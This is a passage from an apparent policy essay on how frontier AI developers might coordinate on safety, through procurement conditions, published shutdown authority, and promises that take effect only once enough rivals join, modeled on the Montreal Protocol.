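Conditions set by customers or insurers avoid the problem differently, because a developer that leaves the body still has to meet them. Suppose a government buys AI only from developers that pass an outside test. In the three-developer example, if those sales are worth another 6 to C and depend on meeting the body's standard, C will accept a standard of 4 instead of 2. The government should require the test rather than membership, because members could otherwise use the body to keep smaller rivals out of public contracts. The condition has little effect on a developer that sells nothing to the government. An insurer's condition has the same limit unless the law requires developers to buy insurance.

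Rosenbacke and colleagues would start by asking each laboratory to do something it can do without its rivals: publish who can stop a model, whether anyone has ever used or tested that power, and how long it takes to build a system compared with the time needed to check it. A company could still abandon a safety promise, but outsiders would have a record to compare with its later conduct. They list fifty older safeguards, such as the football referee and the second signature, and find that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted alone. That is encouraging, but the list covers only safeguards that people still remember, so it omits first steps that led nowhere.

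The remaining remedy is a commitment that binds only once enough rivals have joined. Suppose that waiting 30 days costs Arden $200 million if its rivals release in the meantime, but only $20 million if everyone waits. Lowering the risk of a disaster that would damage the whole industry is also worth $50 million to Arden. It will not wait alone, but it gains $30 million if all six developers wait. It can therefore safely sign a promise that takes effect only once all six have signed. Such a promise would fit Anthropic's stated reason for changing its policy better than a condition based on the company's lead.

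Requiring all six companies to sign gives the last one a veto, which it could use to demand a weaker rule. Requiring only four avoids this, but those four would lose customers if the other two had the best models. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, addressed this problem by requiring at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. An AI agreement could instead count shares of the computing power used to train frontier models, if developers were willing to disclose them.

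Such a promise is also the kind of agreement between rivals that competition law treats most harshly, so it would probably need the exemption that Congress is considering. It would have to cover departures as well. If the promise lapses when one company leaves, a single exit frees everyone, as in the cascade. If it does not lapse, the companies that stay have to keep waiting while the one that left takes their customers. A notice period of several months would at least give the others time to persuade the company to stay, or to ask the government to step in, before they had to decide whether to leave too.
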